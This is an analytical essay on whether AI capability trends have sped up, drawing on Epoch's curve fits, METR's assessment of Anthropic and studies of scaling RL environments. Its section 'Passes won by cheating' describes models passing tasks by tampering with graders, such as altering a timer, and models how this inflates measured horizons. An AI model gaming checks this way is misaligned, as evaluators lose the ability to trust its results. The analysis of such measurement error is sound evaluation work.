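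Because the mathematics benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring, Epoch put them on one scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. For WeirdML, Epoch first corrected each score for guessing and for a ceiling on some questions. If blind guessing earns 10% and the best attainable score is 90%, a raw score of 50% becomes 0.5.

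Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares, with $t$ as the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump and a change of slope between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Changes once, if at all |
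| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better than a straight line, whether or not progress has sped up. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff, measured its error on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves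 by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that beat all earlier ones, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one of them by interpolating between releases so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. Epoch then dropped single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and noted every curve that beat the leading curve in at least 5% of these trials. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

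Fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, METR's time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

Because each group has its own line, a jump between the groups doesn't change either line's slope, though it would change the slope of a single line fitted to both groups. A fixed boost that arrived with the first reasoning models would therefore appear in Epoch's results as part of the jump. It wouldn't explain the faster trend among reasoning models, which could come from real progress or a boost that has kept growing.

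It is unclear how much faster the trend is. Several of the other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. A steeper straight line and a curve that keeps bending upward give similar forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

### The benchmark that did not speed up

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch suggests this may be because of the benchmark's unusual conditions. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and recent RL training has not focused on this setup. If that explanation is right, the result fits a growing boost, since scores accelerate on benchmarks close to the training environments but keep their old pace on a more distant one.

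The evidence for this is thin. Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, and warns that a real bend might not show up in so little data. The forecasting test also favours the straight line, because at the first cutoff, in January 2025, a separate line for reasoning models would have rested on very few points. It could have forecast poorly even if progress had sped up with reasoning models.

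The five-attempt limit is a further problem because it restricts how much computation a model can use. Reasoning models get part of their advantage from long reasoning and repeated attempts. WeirdML scores could therefore stay on their old trend line even if RL training had made models better at everything. Rerunning the benchmark with tools and fifty attempts would help distinguish the explanations. If newer models then rose above the old line, that would mean the limit had been holding them back, whereas if they stayed on it, narrow training would be the more likely cause.

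Epoch cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly tried to improve. They are therefore not three independent confirmations that AI progress in general has sped up. If training on checkable tasks inflates one, it probably inflates the others.

### A step or a slope in Anthropic's scores

The same question arises for a single company in the dispute over Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it reported a straight-line fit through eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released shortly before Opus 4.7, was 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error of the old trend.

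At the old pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Mythos Preview could have gained them in one step, since it came from a much larger training run. Or Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled about five months earlier, in which case any frontier model would have been that far above the line. One model isn't enough to tell which happened.

Opus 4.7 is evidence for the step, because it was a newer model of the older size and was still close to the old trend. However, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 didn't directly enter its slope comparison, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Fits that use only record-setting models leave out this kind of evidence.

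Scores from later models should distinguish the two readings, because a step leaves a constant gap above the old line, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap. The table shows the gap under three readings. It uses Anthropic's old slope of 13.6, dates the change of pace to October 2025, as METR does, and places Mythos Preview six months later.

| Reading | Gap after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
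|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 5.8 points, then the old slope | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| No step, slope 1.9 times as steep from October 2025 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 24.5 |
| Step of 5.8 points, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 5.8 | 10.1 | 18.7 |

After a year, a one-time jump followed by the old slope is easy to distinguish from the other two readings, which differ from each other by only about two points, or a month of progress at the faster pace.

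METR's November 2026 assessment added three internal models, Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores are too high to be explained by a one-time rise in level alone, and METR's estimate of 1.9 includes them. An earlier Anthropic estimate, in the system card (the safety and capability report) for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, according to thezvi.

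The size of the change depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, using a different method. According to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord argues that larger training runs usually bring a one-off jump, so an analyst should remove the jump at Mythos before measuring the slope.

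A rough calculation supports his concern. Suppose the pace of progress stayed constant except for a lasting 5.8-point step halfway through the year from October 2025. A separate line fitted to that year would be too steep by 8.7 points a year, making progress look 1.6 times as fast. A line that had to join the old one in October 2025 would make it look 1.5 times as fast. The step alone could therefore produce the lower end of METR's interval (1.5 to 2.8), but not the central estimate of 1.9.

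Curves that combine a step with a steeper slope fit the data well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with Claude's help. One version has a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to put it to use, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

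The internal models also add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date on the chart as a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. If so, a lucky or unlucky pretraining result would shift both points, and the fit would count it twice.

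A step can also look like a slope for a while. Developers often train smaller models on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and Anthropic's Opus models could have caught up with Mythos this way over several releases. dprkay's fit without the Mythos models gives a slope of 34.8 points a year since the change, steeper than the 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that some of the Opus gain is catch-up, but not all of it, because the latest Opus models are already close to the Mythos line.

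These choices also matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, which includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold at the time. With Ord's figure of 1.4, scores alone would leave Anthropic well short of a doubling.

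### What METR credits for the speed-up

METR says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute didn't cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that even if training compute grew at its usual rate, and so can't explain a steeper slope, Anthropic could still have got a jump in capability by concentrating its spending on one very large run.

According to Rodriguez's account of the report, other ordinary causes include a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. METR thinks these causes may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. For AECI scores to keep growing 1.9 times as fast for a year, something had to add about 12 points beyond the old trend, twice the jump at Mythos Preview. A single breakthrough would have to be enormous to add that much, and growth would then fall back to the old rate.

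A lasting speed-up is good evidence against a one-off cause, but it doesn't count against targeting, because the boost from targeting can grow over time. If a company covers more kinds of task with RL environments every quarter, its benchmark scores can keep rising at the faster rate for as long as the expansion continues.

METR tentatively attributes 80% of the present acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Some of the evidence is public. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR calls such self-reports challenging to interpret.

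Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked out how large the effect on researchers would have to be. She treats AI progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps its old growth rate, algorithms must improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. In the notation used here, let $r$ be the overall speed-up and $k$ the ratio of compute's old contribution to that of algorithms. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by

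$$x = r + (r-1)k$$

With $r = 2$ and $k$ between 0.5 and 1, $x$ is 2.5 to 3, the range Cotra gives. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Algorithmic research also needs compute for experiments, and if that compute matters as much as researchers' labour, labour must speed up by the square of $x$, about 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas run out faster when progress is faster, so Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps 10, close to the figure the staff report.

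The agreement with the staff's reports is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation assumes that capability progress has doubled in pace. With Ord's speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same formula gives an $x$ of 1.6 to 1.8, and labour needs to be only about three times as fast. If researchers are 12 times as productive, either progress has sped up more than 1.4 times or labour matters less than the model assumes. If the staff overestimate their gains, as people often do, the poll doesn't show which speed-up is right.

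A more direct check would need the evidence that METR saw inside Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says the people working on it were very uncertain how to combine them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster.

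The redactions cover at least one cause other than AI. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report whose favoured interpretation is a "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the eleven researchers quoted there also mention hiring, and one of them considers it the biggest factor. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to doubts about the scores by noting that they weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, and METR says the redacted evidence strengthened its belief in the doubling. That may be right, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

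### How targeting could fit the public findings

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, lists three possible reasons for an overestimate among the limitations: the index's focus on checkable tasks, the slow early growth, and too little weight on factors other than AI in Anthropic's research. Targeting is not on the list, but it would act through the focus on checkable tasks.

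One reason METR gives for why its estimate might be too low also counts against a growing boost. Growth in the AECI has at times understated the growth of real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where METR observes that scores have barely sped up even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. A growing boost would instead make scores pull ahead of what the models can do elsewhere. The example shows that the index doesn't exaggerate progress in every field, but it is weak evidence about programming, where automatic grading is easiest.

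Rodriguez writes that METR offers two explanations for why Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller against its rivals than against its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests. If its models stayed less tuned, Anthropic's own record is a cleaner measure of progress than a record that includes rivals' models. But if Anthropic used to train less on benchmark-like tasks and has since closed that gap, some of the steeper slope since October 2025 would come from targeting benchmarks.

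Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance doesn't rule out targeting either, because AI can do the targeting. Claude can write training tasks and graders, and dprkay mentions that companies selling RL environments also benefit from access to better models. At METR's 80%, about 9.8 of the extra 12.2 points a year in the 1.9 reading come from AI assistance. If half of those came from AI-written environments whose benefits stayed within checkable tasks, 4.9 points a year would be a growing boost rather than general progress. METR's 80% would still be correct, but general progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.9.

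Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli reanalysed public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. His check supports the claim that the rise in Anthropic's scores has sped up. Finding out whether ordinary work has sped up as much requires data from outside the benchmarks, such as the companies' own records of completed tasks.

### The same bend a year earlier at OpenAI

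A rival account compares when the trend steepened at different companies. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) broke the frontier ECI down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread. The slope of the overall frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their slope doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without including internal models.

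According to nostalgebraist, each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier did not speed up twice. Nobody credits AI coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, since the agents were too weak then. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning RL, arriving about a year later.

The account explains both bends with one cause. It also explains why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. A late adopter's scores would rise quickly compared with those of its own earlier models, but much less compared with those of competitors that had already made the change.

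The main difficulty with this account is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The account holds only if Anthropic did not scale up RL on such models until later in the year. That is possible, since a company can release its first reasoning model long before it devotes most of its training effort to reasoning. Figures for Anthropic's RL compute over time could settle the point. METR saw such figures, and thezvi's summary of METR's access lists training compute by domain among the data, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description.

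If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration came from the kind of training that can also produce a targeting boost, which wouldn't tell us how much of the gain carries over to other work. It would change what to expect next, though, because a speed-up from AI assistance might compound as the assistants improve, while one from adopting RL should level off when RL can't take a larger share of training compute. dprkay suspects that the share is already so high that it might not be able to double again.

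### More computation per task

Epoch lists three changes that happened over the same few months in 2024. Developers used more RL after pretraining, models began to produce reasoning tokens (the units of text in which they write out intermediate steps), and companies used more computation when running models. The extra computation can steepen a trend even if the models themselves improve at a constant rate.

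Suppose each tenfold increase in spending per task adds one doubling to a model's time horizon, and developers increase that spending tenfold every year. The measured slope is then one doubling a year higher than at constant spending. If METR's 4.1 doublings a year since 2024 included this effect, the slope at constant spending would be 3.1 doublings a year, and the doubling time would be 3.9 months instead of 2.9.

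The extra doubling isn't a targeting boost, because the model can complete the longer task and would do the same on ordinary work if a customer paid for it. But the trend can't continue once spending stops rising. A person who costs $100 an hour charges $800 for an eight-hour task. If a model's attempt costs $1 at first and the cost rises tenfold each year, it will reach $800 after 2.9 years. Beyond that point, an employer would gain little by spending more. The same limit applies to AI research assistants inside the companies. dprkay thinks spending on tokens per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes untenable.

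Analysts can remove this effect by comparing models at the same cost per task. According to thezvi's summary, METR's data for the AECI included how much agents spent on a sample of tasks, so METR had at least some of the data needed for this comparison. Separating the effect of computation from that of RL is harder. RL teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, so a thousand extra steps may help a model with that training far more than one without it. Because the two effects multiply, simple subtraction can't show how much each contributed.

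### Passes won by cheating

A model can also pass a task without completing it as intended. In METR's task of speeding up a trading-strategy tester, a model could write a faster program, or it could alter the timer that measures its speed. If the grader checks only the reported time, both attempts pass. RL rewards whatever the grader accepts, so training with flawed graders can make this behaviour more common.

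An evaluator who finds that a model cheated on some attempts can count those attempts as passes, count them as failures or leave them out. Each choice gives a different horizon. Suppose a model's honest horizon is four hours, METR's curve has a steepness of $\beta = 1$, and the model cheats in a way that fools the grader. It might cheat on a fifth of the attempts it would otherwise fail, or on a fifth of all attempts, including some it could have passed honestly.

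| Treatment of cheating | Cheats only where it would fail | Cheats on a fifth of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes | 6.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Left out | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Counted as failures | 4 hours | 2.4 hours |

Counting cheating as success inflates the horizon by a factor of $1/(1-2k)$, where $k$ is the cheating rate, whether cheating is unrelated to difficulty or happens only when the model is stuck. The same formula applies to targeting that solves a share $k$ of tasks at any length. The right treatment depends on whether the model would have passed without cheating, which the evaluator can't observe. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated is accurate in the first case, and counting them as failures is accurate in the second.

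Cheating distorts the slope when it becomes more common over time. If the rate rises from zero to a fifth over two years and evaluators count cheating as success, the horizon is inflated by 0.7 doublings, or about 0.4 a year. If the rate rises to two fifths, the horizon is inflated by 2.3 doublings, or 1.2 a year. Applying the same rule to all models doesn't solve this, because the error depends on the cheating rate, which changes between models. Evaluators can limit the error by reading the attempts and reporting the horizon under each rule. When the three figures are close, cheating has little effect on the trend.

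### Why the date of a bend doesn't identify its cause

All these explanations predict an upward bend in roughly the same place. A fitted curve contains only scores and dates, so it can show that the slope changed in 2024 or in October 2025, but not what else changed at those times.

Adding the candidate causes to the fit doesn't help much. If RL compute and spending per task both grew tenfold a year, any split of the total effect between them would fit the data equally well. Attributing one doubling of the horizon a year to RL and none to spending gives the same line as attributing half a doubling to each. In practice their growth differs slightly, and Epoch describes the changes of 2024 as correlated but not identical. These small differences could in principle separate the two effects, but with a few dozen models and horizons that may be off by a factor of two, the estimates would be too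 uncertain to use.

Training toward benchmarks can also make capability trends look more regular than they are. dprkay raises the possibility that the ECI and AECI tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to model progress, or because developers train in response to the benchmarks. In the latter case, a straight line might mean only that companies close gaps about as fast as new benchmarks reveal them.

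Comparisons help more when the possible causes vary separately. nostalgebraist's breakdown separates them by company, because OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, when the available agents differed greatly in strength. WeirdML separates them by benchmark, though it differs from the other benchmarks in both its distance from training and its limits on computation. The cleanest comparison would vary the number or kind of RL environments for otherwise identical models, hold computation fixed, and test the models on work that the environments didn't cover.

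## Training experiments: how gains grow with more environments and how far they carry over

Several research groups ran parts of that comparison in 2025 and 2026. They trained copies of one model on different numbers or kinds of environments, then tested the copies on the same benchmarks.

### Adding more tasks of the same kind

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (*Marathoner*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with nine billion parameters, to do software jobs that take an agent hours. They made 100,000 tasks from pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit to a shared codebase. Each task starts from the code just before the change, and the agent succeeds if its own version passes the project's tests. They first trained the model on 40,820 successful attempts by a much larger model, Kimi K3, and then trained it with RL.

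Zhang and colleagues trained models with RL on 1,000 to 8,000 tasks and tested them on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very hard engineering problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Scores on both rose consistently with more tasks. Training on all 8,000 raised the FrontierSWE score from 18.2 to 26.4 and the Terminal-Bench score from 49.7 to 57.2, an average of about one point per thousand tasks. Scores were still rising at 8,000 tasks, but we can't tell from these averages whether the gains were shrinking.

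Two other studies report scores at several dataset sizes. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed working features from open-source programs and had an agent rebuild them, graded by hidden tests. It trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,545 of these tasks, with the same settings each time. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model. One copy planted bugs in working code, and another learned to repair them with help from a stronger model's solutions. Runs started from 101, 400 or 1,000 real programming issues, and each stopped when its score on separate development tasks levelled off.

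The table converts the gains into doublings of a time horizon, using the rule that doubling the odds of success on every task doubles the horizon when $\beta = 1$. None of these benchmarks is METR's suite, so the converted sizes are only rough.

| Study and number of tasks | Test | Untrained | Smallest set | Largest set | Doublings from the smallest set | Further doublings from the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
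| Ye and colleagues, 1,000 to 5,545 | Unused tasks of the same kind | 35.0% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Ye and colleagues, 1,000 to 5,545 | DeepSWE (repairs to real codebases) | 10.0% | 17.6% | 21.7% | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Liang and colleagues, 101 to 1,000 | SWE-bench Pro (repairs to real codebases) | 27.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Liang and colleagues, 101 to 1,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 11.0% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

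In the first study, the first thousand tasks produced about two thirds of the total gain on both tests. After that, each extra thousand added between half a point and one point, and the gain per thousand fell on one test and rose on the other. These results are roughly consistent with every tenfold increase in tasks adding a fixed amount. In the second study, ten times as many starting issues added only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, about as much as scores varied between repeated evaluations of the same model.

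Studies outside software repair also find shrinking gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), researchers from Renmin University and ByteDance raised the number of simulated tool-use environments from zero to about 2,000. The average score over four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller but still positive gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also describes diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the second step added fewer environments, so a smaller gain was to be expected. *SWE-Dev* (2025) varied the number of recorded attempts used for training instead of the number of tasks, and scores rose with more data for both a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model.

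### Choosing better tasks

The quality of training tasks can matter more than their number. Ye and colleagues trained another copy of their model on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. Their filters remove tasks with leaked solutions, faulty tests or outcomes that never vary. This copy scored about 17.1% on DeepSWE and 40.2% on tasks of the same kind that it had not trained on, slightly below the copy trained on 1,000 filtered tasks.

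Gains also depend on how well the tasks suit the learner. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies a weakness from an agent's attempts and changes an existing environment so that the agent has to work on it. For example, if an agent tends to submit code without testing it, the altered environment rejects submissions until the agent has run the tests. Without this training, the agent solved 47.7% of the test issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. After training on 300 environments, it solved 54.8% with targeted environments, 52.1% with unmodified ones and 50.4% with automatically generated bugs. By then, the score was still rising with targeted environments but had flattened with the other two.

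In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the agent drew 15 pieces of written advice from its attempts and consulted them later, but the model wasn't retrained. The result therefore shows that the choice of environments affects how soon returns diminish, but it doesn't show how different the result would be with RL. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly made existing environments harder and trained models on recorded solutions. These models beat models trained on solutions to the original environments in all nine comparisons.

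Zhang and colleagues also found that the kind of task affected the score. Of their 8,000 RL tasks, 3,000 were chains of five smaller tasks that the agent had to finish in one run. When they varied the chain length but kept the number of tasks constant, the FrontierSWE score was 23.8 with chains of two, 26.4 with chains of five and 24.8 with chains of nine. They suggest that very long chains differ too much from mainstream benchmarks. If so, a closer resemblance to the benchmarks accounted for up to 1.6 points, a fifth of the total gain from RL. FrontierSWE has only 17 problems, so a difference that small could also be noise.

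The same experiment shows how training can target a benchmark without anyone writing tasks for it. Zhang and colleagues adopted the chain length that scored best on the two benchmarks and reported the final model's results on those same benchmarks, though they describe their training as free of benchmark-specific optimisation. A company that repeated this process with every model would bring its environments closer to the benchmarks each time, even if the number of environments stayed the same.

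### From unseen levels to unfamiliar work

Researchers studied carry-over in video games before they studied it in language models. In 2019 and 2020, the CoinRun and Procgen experiments trained agents on some program-generated game levels and tested them on others. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew.

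*DeliveryGym* (2026) applies a similar design to an agent that plans delivery shifts in simulated cities. Every agent practiced for 2,400 attempts and was tested on the same maps. Raising the number of training cities from one to eight increased the agent's income by 61%. The last doubling, from four to eight, added 14%, so the first two added about 19% each on average. Expanding the pool of tasks within a single city from 200 to 144,000 raised income less, by 47%, and the final step, a 45-fold increase, added only 11%.

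New cities still involve the same job. For software agents, Ye and colleagues report the most encouraging evidence of wider carry-over. Their model improved on all five outside benchmarks, and they checked that none of the test tasks were in the training set. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 its score rose from 63.7% to 72.2%, a gain of 0.57 doublings, almost the same as the 0.59 on held-out tasks of the kind used in training. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs, the share of nearly complete programs rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

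Ye and colleagues also looked for the habits behind these gains. The number of reading and search requests the agent made before its first edit rose during training from about 27 to 40, and on Terminal-Bench from 12 to 17. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than others at the same task. Reading code before changing it and testing the result are useful in most programming, so it makes sense that these habits carried over.

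In *Marathoner*, the gains from RL were less even. The score on SWE-bench Verified, whose GitHub issues resemble the training tasks, rose from 58.4% to 77.5%, or 1.3 doublings. The gain on Terminal-Bench was 0.44 doublings, a third as much. Some of the difference could come from overlap between the GitHub projects used for training and testing. The earlier stage, in which the model learned from Kimi K3's solutions, produced a larger gain on Terminal-Bench (1.4 doublings) than on SWE-bench Verified (0.85). The rate of carry-over therefore varied between training stages, even for a single model.

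Liang and colleagues also found that two training methods produced similar gains on the targeted kind of work, but only one helped elsewhere. When their model learned from a stronger model's solutions to more than 6,500 synthetic bugs, its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 27.7% to 30.8%, while its Terminal-Bench score fell from 11.0% to 9.8%, a change within the noise. After two rounds of their own method, the model scored 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 17.2% on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench scores were no higher when that method started with 1,000 issues than with 101.

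In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues used RL to update the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with either the original environments or reshaped versions of them. Reshaping raised the success rate from 81.4% to 87.9% on the kinds of chores seen in training. On unfamiliar kinds, the rate went from 89.6% to 88.8%, so the extra gain did not carry over, although a rate near 90% left little room for improvement. When they gave a different model written advice instead of RL training, reshaping helped more on unfamiliar chores (61.4% to 70.4%) than on familiar ones (63.3% to 66.2%).

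Gains carry over less reliably between entirely different environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents by RL in one environment and tested them in others. Most of the effects were positive, but 7-billion-parameter models trained on BabyAI, a simple instruction-following game, scored 3.2 points lower on average in the other environments. Their score on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

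*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of trends in RL environments, offers a possible explanation by describing RL on language models as mainly drawing out and refining knowledge from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Training in other areas helps very little with subjects that pretraining hardly covers, such as abstract logic. If this is right, RL on a given pretrained model runs out of knowledge to draw out, so its gain looks more like a jump in level than a lasting change in slope. Better pretraining would then leave more for RL to draw out in the next generation.

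### From one training run to a trend

Diminishing returns within one training run don't prevent a boost from growing across generations. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of environments, $N$, adds $k$ doublings to the horizon. If companies multiply $N$ by a factor $F$ every year, the gain grows by

$$g = k\log_{10}F$$

doublings a year. It grows at a steady rate because the exponential growth in environments cancels the diminishing returns. If companies instead add the same number every year, the growth fades. With $k = 0.5$ and 10,000 new environments a year, the second year adds 0.15 doublings and the tenth adds 0.02.

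Dividing the further gains in the table by the number of tenfold increases in environments gives rough values for $k$ of 0.5 on DeepSWE, 0.27 on unused *CodeMidas* tasks and 0.09 on SWE-bench Pro. If the number of environments grows tenfold every year and none of the gain carries over, the boost grows by 0.1 to 0.5 doublings a year. METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 would then correspond to a true doubling time of 91 to 101 days, or up to about 112 days with the flatter curve of $\beta = 0.6$.

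This is a small error. The number of environments would have to grow more than 10,000-fold a year to account for the whole speed-up since 2024, about 2.2 doublings a year, so adding more of the same kind of task is unlikely to explain it on its own. For the boost to grow faster, something else would have to change, such as environments resembling the tests more closely each year or much more RL compute going into each environment. Ye and colleagues used the same training settings for every set of tasks, so their figures leave out the effect of extra compute.

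These experiments used models far smaller than those on METR's frontier, so applying their results to the frontier is an extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues say that Kimi K3, the model that supplied their worked examples, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the model they trained. Small models can improve quickly by copying a much stronger one, which a company with the best model cannot do. The experiments also compare copies of one model within a single research project, whereas the METR trend compares successive generations with different pretraining, data and methods.

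Two results come a little closer to comparing successive model generations. Liang and colleagues trained in rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. The model's SWE-bench Pro score rose from 28.5% to 30.2% and then 31.7%, but further rounds with the same 101 issues raised it only to 32.0%. Huang and colleagues tested written advice from targeted environments on four models of different strength. The advice raised the success rates of the two weakest models by 9.3 and 11.1 points, and of the two strongest by less than 5.5 points.

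Both results suggest that reusing the same environments would give a shrinking boost. To avoid this, a company has to keep making new or harder ones, and the work on targeted and hardened environments suggests this is possible. The shrinkage across the four models is weaker evidence, because the models come from different developers and the advice didn't change their weights.

### Whether the RL speed-up is temporary

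RL's effect on the trend also depends on how fast companies can increase RL compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the current pace of growth in time horizons is temporary. Historically, training compute and time horizons both grew by a factor of three to four a year. Horizons have since grown about tenfold a year without a matching rise in total compute. The post attributes the difference to RL, whose compute can outgrow total compute only while it is a small share of the total. The author thought RL could keep its pace for probably not much more than another year, and expected growth in horizons to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027.

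According to the post, two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or two years of progress at the old rate. Models would keep this lead after the slowdown, so a temporary rise in the slope would permanently raise the level. Whether the lead is real depends on how much of the RL gain carries over.

The doubling time that METR published in November 2026 was still 3.6 months, but this doesn't rule out the slowdown that the post predicts, because a straight-line fit responds slowly to a recent change. Suppose horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, and the growth rate then fell steadily through 2026 until it reached the old seven-month pace in December. A line fitted to all three years would give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Even an abrupt return to seven-month doublings in January 2026 would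 give only 4.0 months. METR also changed its tasks, which makes the November figure weaker evidence against a slowdown.

Index scores are better evidence against a slowdown in 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic are 1.9 times the earlier pace, or 1.4 times with other companies' models included, which doesn't look like a return to the old pace. But if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic started large-scale RL later than OpenAI, any slowdown would also reach Anthropic later.

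The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, offers some support for the other side. One commenter on the post reads its plot as showing rapid improvement while companies scaled up RL, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Another notes that Claude Opus 4.6 lies close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% plot, despite its very long 50% horizon. This could mean that the speed-up had already ended for reliable performance, or that noise inflated the latest 50% estimates, as some METR staff reportedly suspect. Both readings rest on only a few models.

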